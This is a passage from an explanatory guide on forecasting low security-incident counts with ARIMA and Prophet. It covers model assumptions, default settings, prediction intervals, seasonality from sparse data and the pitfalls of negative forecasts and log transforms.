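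If the invented counts with a mean of 2 also have a variance of 2, then σ² = 2 × (1 − 0.4²) = 1.68, which gives the following intervals.

| Months ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation of the error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.30 | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.40 | 0.1 to 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.41 | −0.4 to 5.1 |

The third interval includes negative counts, since nothing in the equation rules them out.

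These intervals account for future errors but treat the estimated weights and chosen orders as certain. A few years of monthly counts are too little data to be certain of either, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

### The historical mean and exponential smoothing as special cases

If the search selects ARIMA(0,0,0) with a constant, the model is y_t = c + ε_t. The best estimate of c is the average of all past counts, and that average is the forecast for every future month.

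ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant is simple exponential smoothing, one of the oldest forecasting methods in business. The model is y_t = y_{t−1} + ε_t + θε_{t−1}, so the next forecast is the latest count plus θ times the latest error. If f_t is the forecast that the model had made for month t, the error is y_t − f_t, and

f_{t+1} = y_t + θ(y_t − f_t) = αy_t + (1−α)f_t, with α = 1 + θ

Each forecast is a weighted average of the latest count and the previous forecast, with weight α on the latest count. When θ is 0, α is 1 and the forecast repeats the latest count. As θ approaches −1, α shrinks towards 0 and the forecast hardly responds to new counts.

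Sun and colleagues selected this model and fitted it to the first 266 weeks. They estimated θ at −0.67, so α is 0.33. The latest week gets 33% of the weight in the forecast, the week before it 22%, the one before that 15%, and so on. The forecast is the same for every future week, but the interval widens because the level can drift under this model. If σ² is constant, the variance of the error h weeks ahead is σ²(1 + (h−1)α²), so the standard deviation at twelve weeks is about 1.5 times that at one week.

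Short, noisy series tend to produce models as simple as the historical mean or exponential smoothing, which each have one parameter. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* applied auto.arima to 144 series with fewer than 20 observations each. The chosen model had no parameters for 54 series, one for 73, two for 15 and three for 2. Some other models also have one parameter, so these counts don't show how often auto.arima chose the historical mean or exponential smoothing. The series came from a forecasting competition and were not incident counts.

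Something similar happens with incidents because of how the AIC is calculated. Adding an autoregressive term lowers the first part of the AIC by roughly n·r², where n is the number of months and r is the correlation between neighbouring months, but raises the penalty by 2. With five years of monthly counts, the term is worth including only if r exceeds about 0.18. Incomplete recording can easily push r below that, and the search would then probably select the historical mean.

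This is reasonable for a series with little autocorrelation. But anyone who reports that "ARIMA" predicted breaches should also report the model's orders, because the model may be just an average of past counts.

### Do incident counts meet the assumptions?

ARIMA needs equally spaced observations. Weekly or monthly counts qualify as long as the series includes a zero for each period without incidents. If it omits those periods, the model treats the months on either side of a gap as consecutive. Months also differ in length, so at a constant daily rate January has 11% more incidents than a 28-day February. Chance variation hides this difference in a series with ten incidents a month, but not in one with a thousand. Dividing each count by the number of days in the month corrects for the difference.

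After differencing, the series should be stationary, which *ARIMA* (George, 2025) describes as roughly horizontal, with constant variance and no patterns that are predictable in the long term. Differencing handles a drifting level well but works badly when a new notification law doubles the count in one month, because the lasting jump becomes a single huge change in the differenced series. Incident counts meet the stationarity assumption only over periods when the recording rules stayed much the same.

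Incident counts most clearly violate the assumption of constant variance. When the mean of a Poisson count rises from 4 to 16 incidents a month, its standard deviation doubles from 2 to 4. If the counts are overdispersed, the standard deviation grows faster. An ARIMA model fitted to the whole series uses a single σ², so its intervals are too wide in quiet years and too narrow in busy ones.

One remedy is to model the square root of the count, whose variance is nearly constant for Poisson counts unless the mean is small. Logarithms suit strongly overdispersed counts better, but zero has no logarithm. Sun and colleagues instead let the variance change from week to week, using a method known as GARCH. Their estimates give

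σ_t² = 1.88 + 0.20·ε_{t−1}² + 0.80·σ_{t−1}²

Suppose the model's standard deviation for some week is 10 and the count is 30 above the forecast. The variance for the next week is then 1.88 + 180 + 80 ≈ 262, so the standard deviation rises to about 16. This increase suits attacks that come in bursts. However, a count 30 below the forecast would widen the next interval just as much, whereas a Poisson or negative binomial count becomes less variable when its mean falls.

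The model also assumes that dependence on the past is linear, meaning that the forecast changes in fixed proportion to earlier counts. Even the standard autoregressive model for counts, which *Integer-valued autoregressive models with survival probability driven by a stochastic recurrence equation* (2016) extends, gives linear forecasts. It treats each of last month's incidents as surviving into this month with probability α and adds a random number of new ones. With α = 0.4 and an average of 1.2 new incidents, the expected count after a month with 7 is 0.4 × 7 + 1.2 = 4.0, the same as the AR(1) forecast. Real attacks can still be non-linear. For example, when a software update closes the flaw behind a wave of break-ins, the count may drop sharply within a month instead of falling by a fixed percentage each month.

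Finally, the usual prediction intervals assume normally distributed errors, but counts are whole numbers that can't fall below zero, and their distribution has a longer upper tail. Sun and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with a skewed, heavy-tailed one to fit the weekly infections. The forecast package can also build intervals by drawing at random from the model's past errors, which preserves the long upper tail if the series is long enough to contain some large errors.

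### The case for using ARIMA on counts anyway

A Poisson distribution with a mean of 25 is close to a normal one. The normal 95% interval runs from 15.2 to 34.8, and a Poisson count falls in that range with probability 94.4%. A forecaster with tens of incidents a month would lose very little by treating the counts as continuous.

"Tens of incidents" is enough only if the variance is not much larger than the mean. A Poisson count with a mean of 25 has a skewness, or lopsidedness, of 0.2. A negative binomial count with the same mean and θ = 5 (here the overdispersion parameter, not the moving-average weight) has a skewness of 0.9, and a higher mean would barely reduce it. This is consistent with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose series averaged 25 infections a week and still needed skewed errors.

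An ARIMA forecast of the mean can be useful whatever the shape of the errors, because many users need only the expected count. For example, an insurer that multiplies the expected number of claims by their average cost doesn't need the whole distribution. The model calculates this mean from its weights and past counts.

Statisticians who work on count data mostly doubt that a normal approximation suits counts. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes*, compared normal-based forecasts with those from count models on many kinds of series, including overdispersed series, seasonal series and series with extra zeros. They concluded that forecasters should avoid the normal approximation. The review *Forecasting* (2020) is a little milder. It notes that people sometimes use such approximations for high counts but calls them "particularly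 inappropriate" for low ones.

*Evaluating Approximations of Count Distributions and Forecasts for Poisson-Lindley Integer Autoregressive Processes* (2024) cites an earlier study in which normal-based forecasts, converted to whole numbers, were usually worse than a count model's but sometimes as good. It also cites a study which found that how well the approximation worked depended on how strongly the counts were autocorrelated.

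In the example with 7 incidents last month, the AR(1) and the count model both forecast a mean of 4.0, but their standard deviations differ. If new incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the count model's standard deviation for next month is 1.70, which includes the uncertainty about how many of the 7 will carry over. The AR(1)'s standard deviation is 1.30 after any month. A security team that staffs for the upper end of the forecast interval would therefore be understaffed more often after its worst months if it used ARIMA. For a yearly budget based on the expected total, the two models would do equally well.

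### How much data seasonal terms need

Seasonal terms compare months that are a year apart, and short series have few such pairs. One seasonal difference removes the first 12 months, which have no earlier year to compare with, so 24 monthly counts leave only 12 differences. Estimating a seasonal weight such as Φ then requires pairs of differences that are 12 months apart, and these 12 differences contain none.

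| Months of data | Left after one seasonal difference | Pairs of differences 12 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 0 |
| 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 60 | 48 | 36 |
| 120 | 108 | 96 |

Two years of data provide no pairs for estimating Φ, and three years provide only 12. Current versions of auto.arima don't take a seasonal difference if the series has 24 months or fewer. In simulations, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026, *Foundation or Formula*) found that automatic ARIMA did worst relative to other methods when it was fitted to only two seasonal cycles.

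A seasonal difference on its own also makes forecasts noisy, because the forecast for next March depends on a single earlier March, including that month's chance variation. A seasonal moving-average weight Θ close to −1 reduces this noise by averaging over many earlier years, but estimating Θ well requires many years of data.

SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* (2025) calls for a series of at least 30 observations and warns that estimates from fewer may be poor. *Forecasting very short time series* argues that this minimum has no justification, because the amount of data needed depends on how many parameters the model has and how noisy the series is. The second argument is stronger for incident counts, since thirty months might be plenty for estimating the mean of a steady series but contain only two and a half seasonal cycles.

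The number of incidents matters as well as the number of periods. Goyal and colleagues had about half a year of daily counts from two organisations. They also fitted ARIMAX, which adds input variables to ARIMA, in their case signals from hacker forums, blogs and social media. Employees clicked on malicious links too few times for the model to learn from those events, even though the series had a value for every day.

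North Dakota's twelve usable quarters cover only three seasonal cycles. Collecting more years of data would add cycles, but a longer breach series is more likely to span a change in the recording rules.

If there is good reason to expect a seasonal pattern, a simpler option is to replace the seasonal terms with two variables, sin(2πt/12) and cos(2πt/12). Together they describe one smooth rise and fall a year and need only two weights, which can be estimated from all the months of data. They can't describe a dip confined to December, though, because sharper patterns need more sine and cosine pairs and more data.

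## How is Prophet fitted to incident counts, and what does it assume?

Prophet builds its seasonal pattern from the same sine and cosine pairs, but unlike ARIMA, it fits a curve to the whole history, with the date as its main input, and extends that curve into the future. *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017) presents Prophet as a tool for people who know their data well but have no training in forecasting. Its main example is the number of events that users created on Facebook each day over several years, which has weekly and yearly cycles and a dip around Christmas. Prophet works best with strong seasonal effects and several seasons of history, according to *prophet*, the description of the R package (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026), but incident series often lack both.

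### The parts of the model

Prophet treats each count as a sum:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε_t

Here y(t) is the incident count at time t, g(t) is the trend, s(t) is the seasonal curve, h(t) is the effect of holidays and other listed events, and ε_t is the error.

The default trend consists of straight lines joined end to end. A changepoint is a date at which the slope may change. With changepoints at times s₁, s₂ and so on, the trend is

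g(t) = m + k·t + Σ δ_j · max(0, t − s_j)

where m is the starting level, k is the initial slope and δ_j is the slope added at changepoint s_j. Each term in the sum is zero up to its changepoint and grows steadily afterwards, so the trend can bend but can't jump.

Suppose an invented series starts at 1 incident a month and rises by 0.05 a month, and that from month 15 the slope increases by a further 0.10. The forecast for month 36 is

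1 + 0.05 × 36 + 0.10 × (36 − 15) = 4.9

Without the change in slope it would be 2.8. The two lines are only 0.9 incidents apart at month 24, where the history ends, but the gap keeps widening because Prophet extends the last slope indefinitely.

The seasonal curve is a sum of N cosine and sine pairs:

s(t) = Σ [a_n cos(2πnt/P) + b_n sin(2πnt/P)], for n = 1 to N

P is the length of the cycle, which is 365.25 days for a yearly pattern. Each extra sine and cosine pair lets the seasonal curve change more sharply. By default, Prophet adds the seasonal effect to the trend. The analyst can choose a multiplicative effect instead, so that December, for example, is 20% below the trend whether the trend is at 5 incidents or 50. This makes more sense for counts that have grown a lot.

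The analyst supplies a list of past and future holiday dates. Each holiday has a variable that is 1 on its dates and 0 otherwise, and Prophet estimates one coefficient for it.

Prophet assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation throughout the history, so it has the same trouble with counts as an ordinary ARIMA model. It also assumes that the errors are independent from month to month.

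### How Prophet fits the curve

A curve with this many coefficients could follow every random rise and fall in the past data. Prophet limits this with prior distributions, which specify in advance how large each coefficient is likely to be. The slope changes δ_j have a Laplace prior with a sharp peak at zero, long tails and scale τ. The seasonal and holiday coefficients β_i have normal priors with standard deviations v_i.

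The software then searches for the single set of values that is most probable given both the data and the priors. Statisticians call this maximum a posteriori estimation. Leaving out some minor terms, Prophet maximises

log(L) − Σ|δ_j|/τ − Σβ_i²/(2v_i²)

where L is the likelihood, as in the AIC. The first penalty grows in proportion to the size of each slope change. A penalty of this form sets most of the changes to zero or close to it and keeps those that improve the fit enough. The model code in Debian's *prophet.stan* also has normal priors for the starting level and the initial slope, but they are so wide that they hardly affect the fit.

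Taylor and Letham call this approach curve-fitting and accept that it gives up some advantages of ARIMA, which models how each value depends on earlier ones. Prophet has no term for last month's error, so a surprising count affects the next forecast only by changing the fitted curve. Suppose a series has 2 incidents in each of 23 months and then 7 in the 24th. The AR(1) model from the previous section, with a mean of 2 and φ = 0.4, forecasts 4.0 for the next month and is almost back to 2 within a few months. In Prophet, the 7 is one of 24 points used to fit the trend. If the trend stays straight, it tilts slightly upwards and forecasts 2.8 for the next month, rising to 3.4 a year ahead.

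If one month's attacks tend to carry over into the next, ARIMA's response is better. Prophet's successor, described in Meta AI's *NeuralProphet*, adds autoregression for cases where the near future depends on the current state. But many recorded incident series have little autocorrelation left, so the lack of autoregression does little harm to Prophet's forecasts of them.

### What the defaults mean for 24 monthly counts

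Most users keep Prophet's default settings. The table lists the main defaults from Facebook's *R/prophet.R*, the source code of the R version, and what they mean for two years of monthly counts.

| Setting | Default | With 24 monthly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate changepoints | 25, spread evenly over the first 80% of the history | 18, one in every month from 2 to 19 |
| Prior scale τ for slope changes | 0.05 | About 0.013 incidents a month, if the largest count is 6 |
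| Yearly seasonal curve | 10 pairs (20 coefficients) if the history spans at least 730 days | Off |
| Prior standard deviation for seasonal coefficients | 10 | Irrelevant while the curve is off |
| Prediction interval | 80% | 80% |

With 24 months of data, Prophet's code allows at most 18 changepoints, one fewer than 80% of the number of months, rounded down. Facebook's *Trend Changepoints* explains that the last 20% of the series has none so that Prophet doesn't fit a new trend to fluctuations at the end. This also makes Prophet slow to adjust to real changes. One of Taylor and Letham's forecasts missed a recent change in the trend of Facebook events until they added three more months of data.

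Prophet first divides the counts by the largest one and rescales time so that the history runs from 0 to 1, so the value 0.05 is in these rescaled units rather than in incidents. If the largest count is 6 and the first and last dates are 23 months apart, τ is 0.05 × 6/23 ≈ 0.013 incidents a month. The invented trend's slope change of 0.10 is 7.7 times as large, so the penalty is 7.7. If the monthly noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, about what Poisson counts at these levels would have, the change improves log(L) by only about 0.2 on average. This is less than the penalty, so Prophet would leave the line straight. The best straight line through the same trend gives 3.8 for month 36, instead of 4.9.

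Raising τ makes the trend more flexible, and Facebook's documentation includes an example with 0.5, but this wouldn't help much here. Even if the analyst knew that the slope changed in month 15, an estimate of the change from 24 such counts would have a standard error of about 0.18, nearly twice the change itself. With a looser prior, Prophet would often extend a chance fluctuation into the future. Taylor and Letham doubt that analysts usually have enough history to choose the prior scales by testing them on past data, and they leave the choice to the analyst's judgement.

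When fitted to two years of low monthly counts, Prophet with its default settings is little more than a straight-line regression on the date. If the analyst selects the flat trend, which has no slope, the forecast is close to the historical mean. As with ARIMA, a report that Prophet predicted breaches should include the settings.

### The seasonal curve after two years

Prophet requires dates spanning at least 730 days to fit a yearly curve. Twenty-four dates at the start of each month span only about 700 days, so Prophet adds the curve, with its 20 coefficients, at the 25th month. The model then has 42 quantities to estimate from 25 counts: the starting level, the initial slope, 19 slope changes, 20 seasonal coefficients and the standard deviation of the noise.

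The priors limit the slope changes but barely limit the seasonal coefficients, whose prior standard deviation of 10 equals ten times the largest count in the history. The history has two counts for almost every calendar month, so the fitted seasonal effect for a month is close to the average deviation of its two counts from the trend, including all the chance variation. If there is no real seasonal pattern, fitting one raises the variance of the forecast error by about half and its standard deviation by about 22%.

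Ten pairs are also more than monthly data can support. Eleven numbers are enough to describe how 12 monthly averages differ from their overall mean, but ten pairs have 20 coefficients, so many combinations of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. These combinations differ mainly in their values for the days between the monthly dates. Facebook's *Sub-daily data* therefore advises users with monthly data to make only monthly forecasts. It also suggests replacing the curve with one 0-or-1 variable for each calendar month, but the model must still estimate a separate effect for every month. Using one or two pairs, or no seasonal curve, is safer for short incident series.

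Forcing the yearly curve on with even less data can produce absurd results. A user on GitHub fitted it to 12 monthly values, all positive and none above 2.5 million. From the same data and code, one version of Prophet forecast 2.9 million for the following January and another forecast −12.4 million. With only one value for each calendar month, it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the rise over the year is trend and how much is seasonal. *Warn when yearly seasonality is forced on with insufficient history* (anp-exe, June 2026) proposed a warning message for such cases, since no change to the software could make the split reliable.

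Small changes to the data can also shift forecasts from longer series. *Unexpected change in predictions on close to identical data*, a report to the Prophet project by gboulmier, describes a 48-month series with values of a million or more. Rounding the values from six decimal places to five raised the forecasts by 12% on average and by up to 24%. The excess of seasonal coefficients may be part of the cause, but the report doesn't establish this. Incident counts have no decimals to round, but an incident reported late can add 1 to a past month's count, which is a far bigger change than the rounding. A simple check is to change one past count by 1, refit the model and see how much the forecasts move.

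### How Prophet builds its prediction intervals

Prophet simulates 1,000 possible futures. In each one, it

1. draws a number of new changepoints, at the same average frequency as in the history, and places them at random dates;
2. draws a slope change for each from a Laplace distribution whose scale λ is the average size of the fitted slope changes, ignoring their signs;
3. adds the seasonal curve and normal noise to the resulting trend.

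The 80% interval for each month runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the simulated counts. ARIMA software usually reports 95% intervals, which are about one and a half times as wide under a normal distribution, so the two models' intervals should be compared at the same level.

Step 2 assumes that the trend will keep changing as often and as much as before. Taylor and Letham call this assumption "fairly strong" and don't expect an 80% interval to contain exactly 80% of future counts. The project's own notebook, reproduced in notebook.community's *Uncertainty Intervals*, describes the assumption as probably untrue.

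Prophet's intervals can be too narrow because it averages the size of past slope changes over all candidate changepoints, including unused ones. In the invented trend, suppose the analyst has loosened the prior enough for Prophet to keep the slope change of 0.10 in month 15, while the other 17 candidate changepoints stay at zero. The average size is then 0.10/18 ≈ 0.0056. Over the next 12 months, Prophet simulates about nine changes of roughly this size, which mostly cancel out. By month 36, the simulated trends have a standard deviation of only 0.17 incidents. If the simulation instead used changes of 0.10, up or down, at the actual rate of one in 23 months, the standard deviation would be 0.50.

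Prophet also treats the fitted coefficients as exact, which is a larger problem. With a noise standard deviation of 1.4, its 80% interval for month 36 runs from 3.1 to 6.7. But with 24 noisy counts, the estimated trend at month 36 has a standard error of about 2.2, even when the date of the slope change is known. Including this uncertainty widens the interval to 1.6 to 8.2. The narrower interval would contain the actual count only about half the time, even if the trend continues and the noise doesn't grow with the mean.

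According to the documentation copied in Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, future trend changes are the biggest source of uncertainty. That is plausible for several years of daily data, which are enough to estimate the current trend well. With two years of monthly incident counts, uncertainty about the current trend can matter more.

When Prophet sets every slope change to zero, λ is practically zero too, and the interval is equally wide at every horizon, apart from small simulation differences. If every count in the history is the same, the code also sets the noise to zero. An organisation with no incidents in 24 months therefore gets a forecast of zero with an interval of practically no width. Yet an organisation whose true rate was one incident every two years would have a 37% chance of seeing none in that time.

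With the setting mcmc_samples, Prophet can also sample many plausible sets of coefficients instead of using only the most probable set. The intervals then include uncertainty about the fitted trend and the seasonal curve. Sampling is slower, but seldom too slow for a few dozen counts. Prophet still assumes normal errors, so these intervals can also include negative counts.

### Gaps, zeros and known events

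Prophet doesn't need evenly spaced dates. Taylor and Letham list this as an advantage over ARIMA, since the analyst can delete a doubtful value without having to replace it. The advantage is limited because some ARIMA software, including R's standard function, also accepts missing values if the series keeps an empty place for each one.

This flexibility is useful for incident data with known gaps, such as the early years missing from North Dakota's database. An analyst can leave the missing months blank, and Prophet will fit the trend to the remaining months. The analyst can also leave the latest months blank, since reporting delays make them incomplete.

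A month with no incidents is different, because zero is an observation. Prophet's code deletes rows with a blank count and keeps rows with a zero. Prophet accepts gaps, so it gives no warning if the analyst forgets to add the zeros. The earlier example series of 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 averages 0.6 incidents a month, but 1.5 without its zeros.

The error grows as the series gets sparser. In a Poisson series with 0.5 incidents a month, 61% of months are empty, and the remaining months average 0.5/0.39 ≈ 1.3 incidents. Fitted only to those remaining months, Prophet would forecast about two and a half times the true rate. The opposite mistake, entering a zero for a month with no data, lowers the forecast.

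The analyst can also add the variable L_t for a new notification law as an extra regressor, but must supply its future values. If a known event is more likely to have changed the growth rate than the level, the analyst can specify its date as a changepoint. Prophet still applies the same penalty to slope changes at these dates, so it may shrink the estimated change to zero even when the analyst is sure that the change happened.

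Prophet applies a holiday's effect only to the exact date the analyst lists, and monthly counts are normally dated the first of the month. In a monthly model, a holiday on 25 December therefore has no effect unless the analyst moves it to 1 December. Even then, a yearly seasonal curve would already cover an event that falls in the same month every year. The holiday list is more useful for events that move between months, such as Easter, or for daily counts. If companies do cluster their announcements before holidays, as Edwards and colleagues suggest, a daily model could include the days around each holiday.

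### Can a logistic trend keep forecasts above zero?

A falling straight line eventually becomes negative. If an invented count starts at 3 a month and falls by 0.1 each month, the trend is at 0.6 after two years and reaches zero six months later. Prophet's logistic trend avoids this by levelling off between a minimum and a maximum. In its simplest form, with constant growth and a minimum of zero, it is

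g(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t−m)))

where C is the maximum, which the software calls the cap, k is the growth rate and m is the time at which the trend reaches half of C. Facebook's *Forecasting Growth* explains that the minimum is zero unless the analyst specifies a different floor. Entering a floor of zero therefore changes nothing.

The floor applies only to the trend. Prophet adds the seasonal effect afterwards, so a trend of 0.5 and a seasonal effect of −0.8 give a forecast of −0.3. A multiplicative seasonal effect makes a negative forecast less likely, because the effect would have to be below −100%.

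The intervals aren't bounded either, because the simulation adds the normal noise last. With a trend of 0.5 incidents and a noise standard deviation of 0.7, the 80% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.4, whatever floor is set. The analyst can replace negative values with zero, but this doesn't correct the underlying probabilities.

The logistic trend also requires a cap, and incident counts rarely have an obvious one. Taylor and Letham give the example of Facebook users in a region, who can't outnumber the people with internet access. The number of organisations limits how many can be breached, but it doesn't limit the number of breaches, because one organisation can have several. It is also usually far above the current count.

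The choice of cap matters for long forecasts. For example, two logistic curves with caps of 5 and 100 can both rise from 1 incident a month at the start to 3.1 at month 24. With the cap of 5, the forecast is 4.0 for month 36 and 4.8 for month 60. With the cap of 100, it is 5.4 and then 15.3, because a logistic curve far below its cap grows almost exponentially. An analyst could hardly tell the two curves apart from the 24 months of data. An analyst who only wants to avoid negative forecasts would do better with a flat trend or a model designed for counts.

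### Maintenance and software versions

Prophet has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released on 1 August 2026. According to the project's notes, the maintainers plan no new features and now accept only bug fixes, dependency updates and changes that bring the R version into line with the Python one. Version 1.5.0, released on 5 October, contains mostly fixes. Users can still rely on Prophet for now, but an official option for Poisson or negative binomial errors is unlikely.

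Prophet's R and Python packages are at different versions. The R package on CRAN, the standard R repository, was still at version 1.1.7 in January 2026, and the project describes it as fairly outdated. Anyone comparing forecasts from R and Python should record both version numbers.

Python versions of Prophet before 1.3.0 (January 2026) also have a serious bug, which Ericsson Cognitive Labs' *Prophet* (2026) traced to the way they read dates. They assume that dates are stored in nanoseconds, but some data tools, such as Polars, store them in microseconds. The times used for the seasonal curve are then a thousand times too small, so a yearly cycle stretches over a thousand years. The trend still looks reasonable, and Prophet gives no error or warning. The engineers found the problem only because two apparently identical copies of a dataset produced completely different forecasts. Upgrading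 Prophet or converting the dates to nanoseconds first fixes it. The R code measures time in days and doesn't have this bug.

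## What goes wrong when most periods have few incidents or none?

Both ARIMA and Prophet treat a count as a continuous quantity with normal errors. *Time series of counts*, a textbook section, explains that this makes no noticeable difference when counts never fall below about 100, but that counts of 0, 1 and 2 need other methods. A series with few incidents also contains little information, so one or two events can change the estimated seasonal pattern or the choice of model.

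### Impossible values

Suppose monthly incident counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, so the usual 95% interval, which assumes a normal distribution, runs from −0.9 to 1.9. That normal distribution puts 24% of its probability below zero. Two or more incidents occur in 9% of months, but a 95% interval should leave only 2.5% of months above its upper limit.

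Replacing the lower limit with zero makes the interval look sensible, but 9% of months still exceed the upper limit. Rounding that limit up to 2 helps, because the interval then contains 98.6% of counts. An interval from 0 to 1 contains only 91%, so no range of whole numbers starting at zero contains exactly 95%. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) gives an example in which no set of counts reaches exactly 95%, however long the series. It is therefore better to state the interval's actual probability.

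Setting negative values to zero in a simulation also raises the mean. With the normal distribution above, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6 incidents a month, so an insurer would expect 7.2 incidents a year instead of 6.

Homburg and colleagues measured the extra error from using a normal AR(1) to forecast counts generated by known models. They gave the AR(1) the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as the true count model, then rounded its forecasts up to whole numbers. For Poisson counts with a mean between 1 and 5 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the average absolute error of the central forecast was 1.5 to 3 times the true model's. This is close to a worst case, since the extra error was smaller with weaker autocorrelation, which is more typical of recorded incidents, and it shrank at longer horizons.

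For Poisson counts, the rounded 95% upper limit was usually too high, which is the safer error for a team planning its staffing. The 99% limit was more often too low. When the counts had extra zeros and a low mean, even the 95% limit could be too low. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2021) found in *A performance analysis of prediction intervals for count time series* that normal intervals did considerably worse than intervals from count models.

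A falling trend can push Prophet's whole interval below zero. In GitHub's *Strategies for positive predictions*, Letham tried several remedies on an invented daily series that rises and then falls to zero. Setting negative values to zero gave a forecast of zero with no uncertainty, even though the trend had changed direction before. A logistic trend and a log transform did no better. Users had been asking for Poisson or negative binomial errors since October 2017 (GitHub, *Use Negative Binomial or Poisson to handle counts data?*). Letham built a negative binomial prototype, but its forecasts looked much the same and it had numerical problems on another dataset.

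Letham preferred a fifth remedy, which holds each simulated trend at zero until an upward slope change lifts it again. This restores the possibility that attacks resume. But the noise is still normally distributed, so the upper limit is as unreliable for low counts as before.

Some statisticians require the forecast itself to be a count, which is called coherent forecasting. This rules out −0.9 and 1.9, but it can hide the risk if the user sees only one number. With a mean of 0.5 incidents a month, the median count is zero, so twelve monthly median forecasts add up to zero when the expected total is 6. *Forecasting* warns that any single-number forecast can mislead when counts are low. The probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more incidents are more useful, and the user can calculate both the mean and the upper limit from them.

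### Forecasting the logarithm of the count

Many analysts forecast log(1+y) instead of the count y, adding 1 because zero has no logarithm. They then exponentiate the forecast and subtract 1 to convert it back to a count.

Suppose that half the months have no incidents and half have 3. The transformed values, log(1 + count), are 0 and 1.39. Their average is 0.69, which transforms back to a forecast of 1.0 incidents a month. The actual mean is 1.5, so the forecast is a third too low. This happens because the logarithm compresses large counts more than small ones, which gives busy months too little weight. For Poisson counts with a mean of 0.5, the same procedure gives a forecast of 0.37.

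This bias matters to an insurer, because expected claims depend on the mean. It doesn't affect percentiles, because the transform keeps values in the same order, so the limits of an interval transform back correctly. For the Poisson example, the 95% interval becomes −0.4 to 2.1, and only 1.4% of months exceed the upper limit. The lower limit is still negative, because any forecast of log(1+y) below zero converts to a count between −1 and 0. Letham's note describes the log transform as a guarantee of positive predictions, which is true of log(y), but the code in the note uses log(1+y).

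A common correction adds half the variance of the transformed values before transforming back. In the series of 0s and 3s, this gives 1.54, very close to the true mean. The correction works much less well when one month accounts for most of the incidents. If nineteen months have no incidents and one has 20, the mean is 1.0, but the uncorrected forecast is 0.16 and the corrected one is 0.45.

Statisticians disagree about how much this counts against transforming the data. O'Hara and Kotze simulated negative binomial counts in 2010 and found that log and square-root transforms performed poorly unless the mean was large and the dispersion small, so they recommended count models instead. *Revisiting advice on the analysis of count data* attributed the poor result mainly to the simulations comparing the mean of the transformed counts with the logarithm of the mean count, which is a different quantity.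 This is a fair defence of the transform as a statistical tool, but forecasters confuse the same two quantities when they transform back and call the result the expected count.

The log(1+y) transform can still reduce errors overall by limiting the influence of a few large counts. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, forecast monthly outages of machine learning services with several methods, including TimesFM, a neural network already trained on many other time series. Applying the transform and replacing negative forecasts with zero generally made the forecasts more accurate.

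### Seasonal peaks from one or two incidents

A hypothetical three-year monthly series has a single incident, in October of the third year. A seasonal ARIMA with one seasonal difference and no other terms forecasts each month's count as the count from the same month a year earlier. It therefore forecasts one incident for next October and none for any other month, although the three-year average is only 1/36, or about 0.03 incidents a month.

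Automatic selection would probably avoid this. If the software measures seasonality with calendar-month averages, the seasonal strength F is 0.31, well below the 0.64 needed for a seasonal difference. But a second incident in another October raises F to 0.65, just over the threshold. If the incidents occur in the two latest Octobers, the forecast for the next October is 1, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.4, which excludes zero even though the data contain only two incidents.

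If two incidents fall at random in different months of a three-year series, the probability that they share a calendar month is 2/35, or about 6%. An analyst with twenty such series, perhaps one for each industry, should expect about one to show a yearly peak by chance.

Prophet can produce a yearly pattern from a single incident because its default yearly curve closely follows the average of each calendar month. If the trend is flat and the only incident in three years of data was in October, Prophet forecasts about 0.33 incidents for every future October and about zero for the other months. The yearly total is right, but the forecast puts nearly all the risk in October.

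Limiting the curve to one sine and cosine pair weakens the false pattern but doesn't remove it. The October forecast drops to 0.08. The wave falls as far below its average in April as it rises above it in October, so the April forecast is −0.03.

Series with more incidents have the same problem, but it is less obvious. Suppose incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a constant mean of 0.5 a month for three years. On average, the busiest calendar month will have 1.25 incidents a year, two and a half times the true rate. There is also a 95% chance that at least one calendar month will have no incidents in any year. A bar chart of the averages for each calendar month would show convincing but false high and low seasons.

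Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, stress that having the minimum amount of data for a seasonal model doesn't ensure an adequate estimate. According to *Know your time series*, exponential smoothing with a monthly seasonal pattern needs at least 17 months of data, but seven of the twelve calendar months occur only once in a 17-month series. For sparse incident series, the safest default is to leave seasonality out unless there is a reason for it outside the data, such as a yearly filing deadline.

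### How one late report can change the model

Even without seasonal terms, the choice of model can depend on one incident. In an invented series of 60 months, ten months have one incident each and the rest have none. Three of those ten months immediately follow another month with an incident. The correlation between neighbouring months is 0.16, slightly too low for the AIC to favour an autoregressive term, so the search selects the historical mean, which gives a forecast of 0.17 incidents for every month.

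Then a late report adds an incident to an empty month next to one of the ten, creating a fourth such pair. The correlation rises to 0.22, and the search now selects an AR(1). The forecast is now 0.36 after a month with an incident, more than twice what it was, and 0.14 after an empty month. An analyst might conclude that attackers had begun to strike in successive months, although only one database entry changed.

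Extra terms can make the instability much worse. Yim's seven years of outage data are mostly zeros when split into a monthly series for each cause. For outages caused by experiments, Yim refitted an autoregressive model every month and compared its forecasts with moving averages over five years. The table gives the root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, in Yim's normalised units.

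| Forecast | Error over the last five years | Error over the last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression on 1 month | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Autoregression on 2 months | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| Autoregression on 3 months | 27.0 | 7.6 |
| Autoregression on 4 months | 54.9 | 7.6 |
| Average of the last 8 months | 7.6 | 7.5 |

Over five years, each month added to the autoregression made it less accurate, and with four months its error was seven times that of the moving average. The difference almost disappeared in the last two years, most likely because the model had too little data early on and a longer history to learn from by then. The data cover software outages rather than attacks, but the estimation problem is the same.

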